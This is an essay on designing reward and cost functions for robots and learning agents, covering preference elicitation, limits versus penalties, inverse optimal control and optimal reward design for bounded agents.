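With only two outcomes, a designer can find the weights by hand. Real tasks have more outcomes, and people who know what they want from a robot often can't write a reward function. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure for getting from a description of the task to a full set of weights.

The designer starts by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". She then looks for something she can measure, such as the trip's duration in seconds. It is easy to choose the wrong measure. For collisions, the paper suggests peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), but a cost on either would penalise the emergency stop that prevents a collision.

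Many of the measures will overlap, so the next step is to choose the least burdensome subset. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A measure counts as covered if she includes it or if all its direct causes are covered. She then runs a network-flow algorithm, which Shi and Knox prove finds the least burdensome selection that covers everything she cares about. If speed and following distance are the only causes of hard braking in her graph, she can include those two and leave out hard braking. It is less clear that the selection is a good statement of what matters, because a penalty on speed applies to a method and remains in force on an empty road where speed does no harm.

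In the last step, the program finds the weights by having the designer compare pairs of outcomes. Suppose she knows only that one collision is as bad as somewhere between 0 and 1,024 needless stops. She first compares one collision with 512 stops. If the collision is worse, the weight must be above 512, and she next compares it with 768 stops. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to a width of one stop. With $n$ outcomes, the number of questions grows in proportion to $n \log \kappa$, where $\kappa$ increases with the precision she wants.

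Each question concerns only the range still open, so her answers can't contradict one another. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it means that the procedure can't detect a mistake. If her true figure is 700 and she gets the first question wrong, all her later answers will push the estimate up towards 512. The paper offers proofs and bounds but no experiment, so it doesn't show how well people would cope with the questions.

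Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) did run tests in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, published a month later. Their method, EARS, is for tasks in which trying out policies is slow or dangerous, such as giving insulin to a diabetic. Two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, hold a structured conversation to agree on a small set of measurable outcomes and a plausible range for each. EARS then invents pairs of results within those ranges, and a person or another language model says which result in each pair is better. In a pandemic, for example, the choice might be between a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases and looser rules with more of them. The results in a pair differ in at most two outcomes, and EARS looks for pairs whose ranking depends most on which of the remaining candidate weights are used.

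The researchers tested EARS on simulators of pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two known reward functions to recover in each. They scored each recovered reward by how closely its ranking of simulated runs matched the known reward's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the tests closest to real use, the language model Gemini 3 answered the questions after reading a description like one a careful person might write. On an insulin reward that puts health first, EARS scored 0.85, while prompting Gemini directly to write a reward function from the same description scored 0.27. On one of the traffic rewards, the two methods were about equal (0.95 and 0.94). On the other, EARS scored close to zero and direct prompting scored 0.27.

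Choosing the outcomes first was important. When the researchers skipped that stage in a separate comparison and let the program assign its own values to the simulator's raw readings, the scores for the two insulin rewards fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07.

No people answered any of the questions. The tests in which a known reward supplied the answers used 1,000 or 2,000 questions, which would take a person roughly three to six hours at ten seconds each. The answers in those tests came from a stand-in that the researchers had fitted to the same runs they used for scoring, which probably makes the results look better than they should. The researchers also point out that people may struggle to compare invented results that could never happen.

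EARS also doesn't determine whose preferences to recover. The other insulin reward prioritizes the cost of treatment. If the patient survives, the penalty is 0.32 for a unit of insulin and about 0.13 for a dangerously low glucose reading. EARS recovered this reward slightly better, with a score of 0.89.

### When nobody can defend a price

A designer who can't justify any particular penalty for a collision may still be fairly sure how many collisions are too many, and could state a rule instead. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks in formal logic. For example, a warehouse robot must eventually reach its target and always avoid obstacles, and it learns to maximise the probability of meeting both requirements.

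The statement still contains a trade-off, even though nobody has to choose a number. Staying parked and crashing both count as failures and score 0, while arriving scores 1. Putting these values into the indifference equation gives $p = 0$, so even the smallest chance of arriving is worth any risk of crashing.

A limit on collisions alone avoids this, because the robot can meet it by staying parked. The designer then minimises her other costs subject to the limit. Suppose that a fleet of robots can be more or less cautious, and that keeping expected collisions down to $x$ a year costs $900/x$ hours of delay. She sets a limit of three collisions. Since fewer collisions mean more delay, the best policy uses the whole allowance and causes 300 hours of delay. The standard way to find it is to add a term for the limit, with an unknown weight $\lambda$ called a Lagrange multiplier:

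$$L(x,\lambda) = \frac{900}{x} + \lambda\,(x-3)$$

At the best $x$ the slope is zero, so $\lambda = 900/x^2$, which is 100 when $x = 3$. If she had dropped the limit and added a penalty of 100 hours per collision, she would have got the same policy, because $900/x + 100x$ is lowest when $x$ is 3. The multiplier is the penalty per collision that her limit implies. A limit of one collision a year would imply a penalty of 900 hours.

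When a system learns its policy, the training program can find the multiplier $\lambda$ during training by raising it while the system exceeds the limit and lowering it while the system is below the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) similarly derives an "effective price of overspending" for AI agents with a budget.

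A limit and a price that lead to the same policy in one city can lead to different policies in another. Suppose the fleet moves to a busier city, where the delay is $3{,}600/x$ hours. If the designer keeps the limit, there are still three collisions a year, but the implied price rises to 400 hours per collision. If she keeps the price of 100 hours, the best policy results in six collisions a year. She should keep whichever number she can justify.

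Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested controllers that had to keep rooms in simulated buildings within a comfortable temperature range while using little energy and carbon. One controller treated the range as a limit, and another received a penalty for each degree outside it. The two gave the same results when the penalty was high enough. The penalty that worked best in the 30 training scenarios did 0.2% better there than the limit, but 3.9% worse in 48 new buildings, because keeping rooms comfortable took more energy or carbon in some of them. In Phoenix, it did 11.6% worse than the limit.

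The limit was a good choice partly because the official score gave comfort a weight of 0.6, about four times its implied weight in the training scenarios (0.15). When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with comfort weighted a hundredth as much, a suitable penalty for discomfort beat the limit by 28%, because enforcing the limit sacrificed more on other goals than the comfort was worth.

The form of the penalty also matters. A penalty on the square of the overshoot is close to zero when the overshoot is small, so the system will usually exceed the limit slightly. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties like this generally match a limit only as their weight grows towards infinity, and that very large weights can make a learning system too cautious.

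In some problems, no fixed penalty weight gives the right answer. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for limits over fixed penalties, gives a simple example: minimise $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best choice is $x = \pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is 0.87 and the Lagrange multiplier for the limit is 0.58. But minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ never gives $\pi/6$, whatever the weight $c$. If $c$ is below 1, the answer is $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the answer is 0, where $\sin x$ is further below the limit than it needs to be and $\cos x$ rises to 1. The multiplier still measures how much $\cos x$ would fall if the limit were slightly looser, but using it as the penalty weight doesn't reproduce the limit.

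Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. When the program adjusted the weight during training, 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried brought it that close. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

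Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability is more relevant to the designer's choice. If a company raises its limit from three collisions a year to five, everyone can see what it has done. Lowering the penalty for collisions can also lead to more of them, but the change can pass for routine tuning. They would still use penalties for preferences with no clear threshold, and they concede that a system can meet a limit in training and break it in use.

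A designer who states a limit can also calculate the price it implies and ask whether she would defend that price. If preventing a further 0.01 deaths a year would cost the company $1 million, its limit implies a value of $100 million per life, about seven times the official US figure. The company might loosen the limit, or it might keep it on the grounds that pedestrians, who never agreed to the risk, deserve more protection than the official figure would give them.

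## Does good behaviour show that the costs are right?

If a company's engineers adjust a robot's costs until it drives well, and a year passes without complaints, that record is good evidence about the driving. It is much weaker evidence that the costs are right, because many cost functions lead to the same driving, including some that nobody would defend.

### Starting from the controller

Control engineers usually start with a cost and look for the controller that minimises it, but in the early 1960s a few people tried the reverse. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the equations of the system, and worked out which cost function or functions made the policy optimal in some simple cases. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), posed what he called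 the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find every cost for which a given control law is optimal.

Kalman solved it for the case where the equations of motion and the control law are linear and don't change over time, there is one control input, the controller can measure every variable it needs, and the cost is quadratic with constant weights, as in the LQR method. If you cut the feedback loop at one point and send in an oscillating signal of size 1, the gap between that signal and the one that comes back round the loop is called the return difference. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal exactly when the size of this gap is at least one at every frequency.

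Earlier control engineers valued feedback because it makes a system less sensitive to variations in its parts, such as a motor that weakens with age. Feedback divides the effect of a small variation by the return difference, so a return difference of 2 halves the effect and one of 0.5 doubles it. An optimal controller, in Kalman's sense, is therefore one whose feedback never makes the system more sensitive.

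### A robot on two wheels

Take a delivery robot that balances on two wheels. Let $x$ be how far it leans and $u$ the correction from its motor, and suppose that the lean changes at the rate

$$x' = x + u$$

With no correction the robot leans further and further until it falls. The controller applies $u = -kx$, where $k$ is called the gain, so the lean changes at the rate $(1-k)x$ and shrinks whenever $k$ is above 1. The cost is

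$$J = \int_0^\infty (q x^2 + r u^2)\,dt$$

where $q$ is the weight on leaning and $r$ is the weight on effort. For a robot that starts with a lean of $x_0$, the total works out as

$$J = x_0^2\,\frac{q + r k^2}{2(k-1)}$$

Setting the slope with respect to $k$ to zero shows which weights make a given gain the best one:

$$\frac{q}{r} = k(k-2)$$

A gain of 3 is optimal whenever $q/r = 3$, so the robot would behave identically with weights of 3 and 1 or 300 and 100. This ambiguity is fairly mild because only the ratio matters, and anyone who already knows that the cost has just these two terms can recover the ratio from the robot's behaviour.

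A gain of 1.5 also keeps the robot upright, because the lean then changes at the rate $-0.5x$. But the formula gives $q/r = -0.75$, so no non-negative $q$ makes this controller optimal, and the designer would have to reward leaning. The controller also fails Kalman's condition. For very slow oscillations the size of the return difference is $k-1$, which is 2 for the first controller and only 0.5 for this one.

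The condition is useful because it selects robust controllers. If the motor wears until it delivers 60% of the intended force, the controller with a gain of 3 still works, since the lean changes at the rate $x - 1.8x = -0.8x$. With a gain of 1.5, the rate is $x - 0.9x = 0.1x$, and the robot falls over. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) applies the condition to controllers that learn by copying an expert. The method accepts only controllers that are optimal for some quadratic cost, because those are stable and robust, but the cost doesn't have to describe what the expert wants.

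### Any controller can be optimal

Kalman's condition excludes the gain of 1.5 because the cost has separate terms for leaning and effort. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, also allowed a cross term, which multiplies the two together. They showed that every linear system whose control depends directly on its current state is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For the gain of 1.5, one such cost is

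$$\int_0^\infty (u + 1.5x)^2\,dt = \int_0^\infty (u^2 + 3xu + 2.25x^2)\,dt$$

Expanding the square $(u + 1.5x)^2$ gives the cross term $3xu$. The square can't be negative, and it is zero whenever $u = -1.5x$, so no controller can do better than one that always follows this rule. The cost only penalises the controller for departing from what it already does.

A controller that fails can also be optimal for some cost. With $u = -0.5x$ the lean grows at the rate $0.5x$ and the robot topples, yet this controller minimises the integral of $(u+0.5x)^2$. Kreindler and Jameson showed that if the cost may also include the rate at which the control changes, practically every linear controller with an internal memory is optimal for some such cost. Optimality is therefore very weak evidence that a controller is good if somebody chose the cost afterwards.

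A cross term isn't always a trick, though. Since $x + u$ is the speed at which the robot tilts, a designer who worries about throwing the parcels around might penalise that speed instead of the motor's effort:

$$\int_0^\infty \left((x')^2 + 0.25x^2\right)dt = \int_0^\infty (u^2 + 2xu + 1.25x^2)\,dt$$

The controller that minimises this cost is again $u = -1.5x$. She could have written the cost down before building anything and defended it to a customer who ships eggs. Somebody watching the robot couldn't tell whether its cost came from concern for the eggs or from copying the controller's formula.

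Excluding costs that can be zero while the robot is leaning doesn't help either. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that, for systems that act at regular intervals, any stabilising linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost that is positive unless the error and the effort are both zero. The egg-shipper's cost also has this property.

Engineers sometimes deliberately choose the cost after the controller. According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), finding the best controller for a given cost is practically impossible for nonlinear systems with more than a few variables. Engineers instead construct a family of controllers guaranteed to minimise some "meaningful" cost, which nobody specified in advance. For linear systems, a meaningful cost adds a quadratic penalty on the state to one on the control,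 and each penalty must grow with the quantity it penalises. This rules out $(u+1.5x)^2$. But the penalties don't have to reflect how bad anyone thinks a given lean is compared with a given amount of effort, so a cost can be meaningful in this sense without being a specification.

### Until something changes

Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, worked out the conditions under which two costs lead to the same control law, on the assumption that the equations of motion stay fixed. Outside a textbook they often change. Consider two costs for the balancing robot, one that penalises effort and one that penalises tilting speed:

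$$\int_0^\infty (3x^2 + u^2)\,dt \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^\infty \left(4x^2 + (x')^2\right)dt$$

With the present motor, both costs give the controller $u = -3x$, and the robot rights itself at the rate $-2x$. The company then fits a motor four times as strong, so that $x' = x + 4u$, and the engineers recompute the best controller for each cost.

| | Control law with the new motor | Rate at which the lean changes |
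|---|---|---|
| Penalise effort | $u = -2x$ | $-7x$ |
| Penalise tilting speed | $u = -0.75x$ | $-2x$ |

Under the first cost, the robot jerks upright three and a half times as fast as before, because the same correction takes less effort. Under the second, its movement is unchanged. If the designer cares about the eggs, the first cost was already wrong, but no test with the old motor could have shown this.

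Something similar can happen when only the robot's surroundings change. Suppose one version of the braking robot has a cost of 999 for each collision, and another has a cost of 999 for each person it hits. People in the business park always walk alone, so the two versions make the same choices there. Then the company sends them past a nursery school. The camera picks up a blurry shape that has a 0.05% chance of being five children holding hands. If it is, a robot that drives on would hit all five.

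| | Expected cost of braking | Expected cost of driving on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 per collision | 0.9995 | 0.4995 | Drive on |
| 999 per person hit | 0.9995 | 2.4975 | Brake |

Another million trips around the business park would not have shown the designer which version she had, but she could have settled the matter by asking herself whether hitting five children is worse than hitting one. A designer who arrived at 999 by watching the robot brake might never have had to consider that question.

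### When a belief imitates a cost

A robot's choices depend only on the products of its probabilities and costs. If someone multiplies the probability of one state by ten and divides all the costs in that state by ten, the products stay the same. The probabilities no longer add up to one, but rescaling them all so that they do doesn't change the robot's choices.

Suppose one robot gives odds of 1 to 199 that a pedestrian is ahead and has a collision cost of 999. A second robot gives odds of 10 to 199 and has a collision cost of 99.9. For both, driving on has about five times the expected cost of braking, so both brake despite their different odds and costs. If a sharper image is then 20 times as likely with a pedestrian ahead as without one, both robots multiply their odds by 20 and still make the same choice. So if a detector exaggerates the odds of a pedestrian, a designer could hide the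 fault by lowering the collision cost.

Statisticians know this problem from Herman Rubin, who published a general version of it in 1987. Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, describes Rubin's paper as an attempt to find a consistent alternative to Bayesian decision theory, in which people maximise expected utility using their own probabilities. Rubin made his axioms as weak as he could. They concern only which options a person chooses from a set, and they let her choose at random. One axiom, which Rubin called "nature isn't against you", requires her to choose independently in each of several problems that might come up at random.

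Even these weak axioms led back to something very like expected utility. If $U_i$ is the person's utility when the state of the world is $i$, her overall utility is

$$U = \sum_i w_i U_i$$

The weights $w_i$ need not be probabilities, though they look like them. Her choices within a single state determine $U_i$ only up to its scale and zero point, so doubling $U_i$ and halving $w_i$ changes none of her choices. Even if she has a probability $\pi_i$ for each state, $w_i$ is $\pi_i$ times an arbitrary scale factor. Rubin compared this to combining the preferences of several people, whose utilities also have no common scale.

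A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing the data. Rubin did not think that people needed to separate the prior from the loss to be rational, since they could still maximise the weighted sum. But he kept returning to the point that "the prior and the loss cannot be separated", including in an interview with Bock (2004), *Conversations with Herman Rubin*.

His practical advice was to ask how much damage a choice would do if it were drastically wrong. In his example, a statistician estimates an unknown quantity from one measurement, whose error has a standard deviation of 1. She must choose between two priors centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 1,000. If the measurement is 5, the priors give estimates of 4.95 and 5.00. If it is 2,000, they give 1,980 and 2,000. Using the narrow prior when the wide one is correct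 raises her average squared error from about 1 to about 99, while the opposite mistake raises it only from 0.99 to 1.00. The wide prior is therefore much safer, but comparing the estimates for ordinary measurements such as 5 would not reveal this.

A traditional way to separate beliefs from values is to offer bets. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this inference works only if the prize is worth the same to her in both states, which the usual axioms don't guarantee. Without this assumption, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences. For example, if she would rather win $100 if she falls ill than if she stays well, she may think illness is more likely, or she may expect to need the money more if she is ill.

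Engineers can calibrate a robot's detector and, separately, ask people how bad a collision is, so they don't have to rely on the robot's choices. A designer who tunes the product of probability and cost by watching the robot brake gives up this advantage.

### Is a cost a summary or a reason?

Some people would say none of this is a problem, because there is nothing more to a cost function than the choices it produces. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) describes a long-running disagreement over this. Economists mostly treat utilities as representations of an agent's preferences, while philosophers mostly treat them as psychologically real, so that an agent chooses something because of its utility.

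If utility only summarises choices, tuning the costs works as well as specifying them. A designer who adjusts the costs until the robot makes every choice she approves of has found costs that represent those choices correctly, and that is all it means for the costs to be right. Several cost functions may fit equally well, but this is no more a problem than being able to give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

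The best argument for this view is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem constructs its utilities from a person's preferences between gambles. If utility were instead an independent measure of how much good an outcome does, the theorem would give no reason to average it. A cautious person could satisfy all four axioms and still prefer a guaranteed 50 units of good to an even chance of 0 or 110, although the gamble averages 55. So anyone who relies on the theorem to justify minimising expected cost seems committed to treating costs as summaries of preferences. Okasha thinks that the psychological reading is better for describing how people behave, but that theorists who want to say how people should choose need the reading on which utilities summarise preferences.

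On the other reading, a cost is a reason for a choice, and it can be mistaken even when the choice is fine. Suppose a programmer types "max" where the code should have "min". The robot now picks the action with the highest expected cost, so it drives into people and brakes on empty roads. Its choices are consistent, and they minimise expected cost under a table with every sign reversed, so the reversed table correctly summarises its behaviour. The designer would still say that the code has a bug and keep her original table. She can say so only if her costs are justified by something other than the robot's behaviour.

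A defender of the summary view can reply that the costs should summarise the designer's preferences, not the robot's choices. This is a good reply to the sign error, but it doesn't help outside the nursery. If the designer has only judged encounters with single pedestrians, both versions of the collision cost summarise her judgments equally well. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes the general objection that if utility merely measures preferences, and choices reveal those preferences, decision theory cannot restrict what someone chooses in a new situation. But if the designer believes that each injured child matters, she has a reason that covers the new case.

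Critics also complain that choices don't reveal preferences without some account of beliefs. A robot may take the long way round because its map leaves out the shortcut. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that economists can accept this and still treat preferences as patterns of behaviour, since they need to know something about the chooser's mind only to describe the options. On this account, the robot preferred the long way to the other routes on its map. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) examines three strategies for rescuing the theory and argues that all fail.

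How the options are described also causes trouble, because theorists can excuse preferences that go in a circle the same way they excuse the Allais choices, by counting more outcomes as different. Johanna Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* describes the philosopher John Broome's solution, which is that rationality sometimes requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that a description separates. Somebody then has to decide which distinctions should matter, and they can't work that out from a record of choices.

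A designer who tunes costs can easily introduce the wrong distinctions. If the robot's camera has trouble with blue coats, she could assign a higher cost to hitting people who wear them. The robot would brake for them sooner, and its test results would improve. Nobody thinks that a person in a blue coat matters more than one in red, yet on the summary view her new cost table is more accurate. Once someone replaces the camera, the robot will also brake for people in blue coats earlier than it needs to.

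The view that suits a designer depends partly on how she will use the costs. Thoma's chapter distinguishes using decision theory to judge actions from using it to decide what to do. If the company fixes the balancing robot's gain at 3 and never recomputes it, the machine contains no $q$ or $r$, and any cost that yields the same gain describes it equally well. In that case the summary view seems right, and tuning the costs is just a way of finding the gain. The braking robot, by contrast, computes each new action from its costs, so they have to be right for choices that nobody has made yet. The designer's approval of past choices cannot guarantee that.

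## When does a deliberately different cost function work better?

The case for getting the costs right first depends on the system coming close to minimising them, and many systems don't. A bounded agent cannot find the best policy for its costs because its planning, memory, model of the world or learning is limited. Such an agent sometimes serves the true objective better when given a different one, which is the strongest argument for tuning.

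Suppose the delivery robot is behind a slow walker who will be in the way for ten seconds. Each second of delay costs 1, and crossing to the other side of the pavement to overtake costs 3. The robot should overtake at once, for a total cost of 3 instead of 10. But it plans only two seconds ahead, so it compares 3 for overtaking with 2 for waiting, and waits. It gets the same answer each time it replans, and stays behind the walker for the full ten seconds. If the designer doubles the cost of delay, the robot compares 3 with 4 and overtakes. By her original costs, the total has fallen from 10 to 3, even though the robot now treats delay as twice as bad as she thinks it is.

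### Searching for a better reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formal problem, the optimal reward problem. The designer starts with a function $F$ that scores the whole history $h$ of what a system does, and $F$ states her true objective. She also has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that she could give the system. The best of them is the one that leads to the highest average score:

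$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\left[F(h) \mid \text{the system uses } R\right]$$

The designer searches for a reward $R$ whose resulting behaviour scores well under her own objective $F$, and for each $R$ the system searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. If the set of candidate rewards $\mathcal{R}$ includes $F$ written as a reward, the best reward in the set will do at least as well under $F$ as that one, and may do better.

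Singh and colleagues treated evolution as the designer and let $F$ be the amount of food a simulated animal eats in its lifetime. The animal lives on a grid with boxes in two of the corners. To eat, it has to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions in simulation. The best one gave a hungry animal −0.01 when a box had just opened and −0.05 at most other times, so the animal was better off opening boxes even when they were empty. It spent the first half of its life opening boxes and was ready to use them when the food arrived.

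A designer who runs this search is tuning, because she chooses a reward function by the behaviour it produces. Unlike someone who adjusts a cost until the complaints stop, she judges that behaviour by an explicit objective, $F$, which somebody must specify before the search can begin.

### A bird, a worm and three corridors

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied which of an agent's limitations make a different reward useful. In their first two experiments, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its end. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The true objective is to eat as many worms per step as possible.

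In the first experiment, the bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position it needs a plan eight steps long to reach a reward. With a shorter plan, it often finds no difference between its actions and picks one at random. The researchers gave it a second source of reward, equal to

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation. An action that it took on the previous step earns nothing, and one that it hasn't taken for 100 steps earns 0.99. This encourages the bird to work its way round the grid until the worm comes within range. For each planning depth, a program searched for the best weights on eating and on this bonus.

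At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so it acts at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 and above, the true reward already produces the best behaviour. The benefit appeared at depths in between, and at some of them a bird with the tuned reward did at least as well as a bird that had the true reward and planned two steps further.

In the second experiment, the bird has practically unlimited planning depth, but it can see the worm only when standing on it and doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. The results are averages over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

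| | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Tuned reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird with the true reward did far worse than one that wandered at random, probably because it drew the wrong conclusion from its first meal. Its model of the world then contained one known way to get a reward, which was to return to where it had eaten, and in that model an untried action did nothing. But the new worm is always somewhere else, and it stays there until the bird finds it. Each wasted visit would lower the bird's estimate of its chances at the old spot, but never to zero, which is the value it gave to places where it had never eaten, so it would keep going back. The unbounded agent has the same eyesight but keeps track of where it has looked.

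The tuned reward puts a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the bonus, so an action that the bird hasn't taken for 100 steps earns almost seven times as much as a worm. These weights don't reflect what matters, but they work because the bonus makes the bird search, which its poor memory prevents it from planning to do.

Two further experiments gave the bird a faulty model. In one, the grid had a dark room of two squares that the bird couldn't tell apart. With the true reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The search found a reward that penalised the bird for visiting places where its predictions had been poor. With that reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, up from 0.0138 and close to the best achievable rate of about 0.0903.

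The researchers next put the bird in a different world, where a fan blows it away from the worm. There the true reward led to 0.0335 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 for a reward tuned for the fan and 0.0782 for the reward tuned for the dark room. Sorg and colleagues call this result small and preliminary, but it counts in favour of their approach. A reward that compensates for an agent's weakness can remain useful in new surroundings, as long as the agent still has that weakness.

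They also conjecture that an unbounded agent would gain nothing from a different reward. If nothing restricts the choice of program, the best program for the true reward already achieves the highest possible score, so no other reward can improve on it. The closer a real agent is to being unbounded, the less a designer can gain by giving it a reward that differs from her own objective.

### When the best reward reverses the designer's preferences

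A tuned reward can rank outcomes in the wrong order. *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg's 2011 doctoral thesis, describes an agent that can eat worms or fish, which are worth 0.04 and 1 each to the designer. Worms are easy to find, but to get a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn.

The best reward function depends on how long the agent lives. In a lifetime of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, so the best function strongly rewards eating worms and heavily penalises eating fish. From 26,000 steps upwards, the best function rewards eating fish and penalises eating worms, which keeps the agent from eating its bait. With the designer's own values, even after Sorg added the most helpful constant to all of them, the agent didn't switch to fishing until its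 lifetime was about 40,000 steps long.

The penalty on fish suits an agent with 20,000 steps. If someone later runs the same agent for 50,000 steps without changing the reward, the agent will keep avoiding the best food on the grid. The lifetime at which the penalty stops helping also depends on how much the agent explores, so a change to the learning algorithm can make the reward wrong too.

### Driving with altered costs

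In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of search for a simulated self-driving car. In model predictive control, a common way to steer robots, the planner finds a low-cost plan for the next few steps, carries out the first step, and then plans again. In these tests it planned five steps ahead on drives of 15 or 20 steps. The true cost was a weighted sum of things such as collisions, leaving the road and driving too slowly. A search program tried 85 sets of weights and kept the one that gave the lowest true cost over the whole drive.

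| Situation | Limitation of the planner | Main change to the costs | Fall in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | Looks only five steps ahead | New penalty for staying in the centre of the lane | 86% |
| Another car blocks the way into the right lane | Makes small improvements to a single starting plan | Smaller penalty for collisions, larger one for being far from the right lane | 24% |
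| Slow car straddles two lanes | Ignores the fact that it will plan again | Smaller penalty for driving on the lane line, larger one for driving slowly | 49% |

The first situation resembles the slow walker. Changing lanes costs something immediately, and the time it saves lies beyond the end of the plan.

In the third case, the other driver could choose either lane. The planner assumes it can't change its plan later, so with the true costs both lanes look risky, and the car slows down and picks one arbitrarily. With the altered costs, the car keeps its speed, stays between the lanes, and moves into the free one after the other driver has chosen. A planner that accounted for its own later decisions could have found this behaviour with the true costs.

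The altered costs for the second situation are the most troubling. The car needs to slow down a lot and let the other car pass, but the planner can't find that plan by making small changes to its starting one. Lowering the collision penalty helps the planner find it, and in the simulator the car slowed down and then changed lanes as it should. But anyone who later installed a better planner would have a car that penalises collisions less than its designers think it should. The same problem arises when someone repairs the delivery robot's exaggerating detector.

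Jain and colleagues also added a side wind that the planner's model left out, and new searches found costs that worked about as well as the earlier tuned costs had in still air. Tuned costs didn't always work well from new starting positions. In the first two situations, costs tuned on a single starting position beat the true costs on 24 new ones. In the third, costs tuned on fewer than five positions often did worse than the true costs, which is a small case of reward overfitting (fitting a reward function so closely to one algorithm or setting that it does worse in others).

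Some altered cost always gives the best behaviour, just as every linear controller is optimal for some cost. One such cost penalises any departure from the best actions, but that doesn't help a designer who doesn't already know them. Here, though, a search over ordinary driving costs found a useful one. Engineers still use altered costs. *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning* (2025) does so because a planner with a short horizon can choose actions that are poor for the full task.

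### If nobody can compute the best policy

In *At least it's an ethos?*, a post for a graduate seminar at Berkeley, Ben Recht (2026) argues that the difficulty in these examples is permanent and that better computers will not remove it. He criticises the idea that the right cost function and proper Bayesian updating provide a universal method for making decisions.

Recht first argues that problems of any reasonable complexity can't practically be solved exactly. If ten quantities describe a robot's situation and each can take 100 values, there are $10^{20}$ situations to plan for. Engineers have to approximate, and they can't be sure that they are still solving the original problem. Planning is even harder when the robot can't observe its situation directly. In general, such problems are at best PSPACE-complete, which makes a fast exact method very unlikely, and at worst undecidable, which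 means that no program can solve every case. Recht adds that if a powerful optimiser finds a good answer anyway, it isn't solving the stated problem, and "what it's actually doing is anyone's guess."

Recht then considers a more modest role for costs, as an aid to engineering design. An engineer who has to set a few dozen controller gains will find it easier to adjust the weights $Q$ and $R$, which tie the gains together. The weights are then tuning parameters, and it matters little whether anyone could defend their values. In an earlier post, Recht calls optimal control "merely one tool in the toolbox" for designing feedback systems.

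Kalman's robustness result assumes that the controller can measure every variable it needs. The control theorist John Doyle showed with an example that when some of those variables have to be estimated from noisy measurements, the best controller can be extremely fragile if the model is slightly wrong. According to Recht, real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulations and pilot programmes.

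This is a serious objection to deriving a robot's behaviour from its costs and trusting the result, but a much weaker one to writing the true costs down. Finding the best policy may be hopeless, but anyone with a record of a trip can add up its delays and collisions. Jain and colleagues' car couldn't minimise its true cost either, yet they still used that cost to choose between 85 alternatives. Recht also accepts that designers have to include everything they might care about, whether in the cost, the constraints or the solution method. Without a written objective, the engineers running those simulations and pilots would have to judge whether a change had helped from their impressions alone.

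### Guidance that cancels out

If the true objective is mainly useful as a score, the designer can keep it separate from whatever guides the robot. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that guiding the robot with one form of reward shaping does not change which policy is best.

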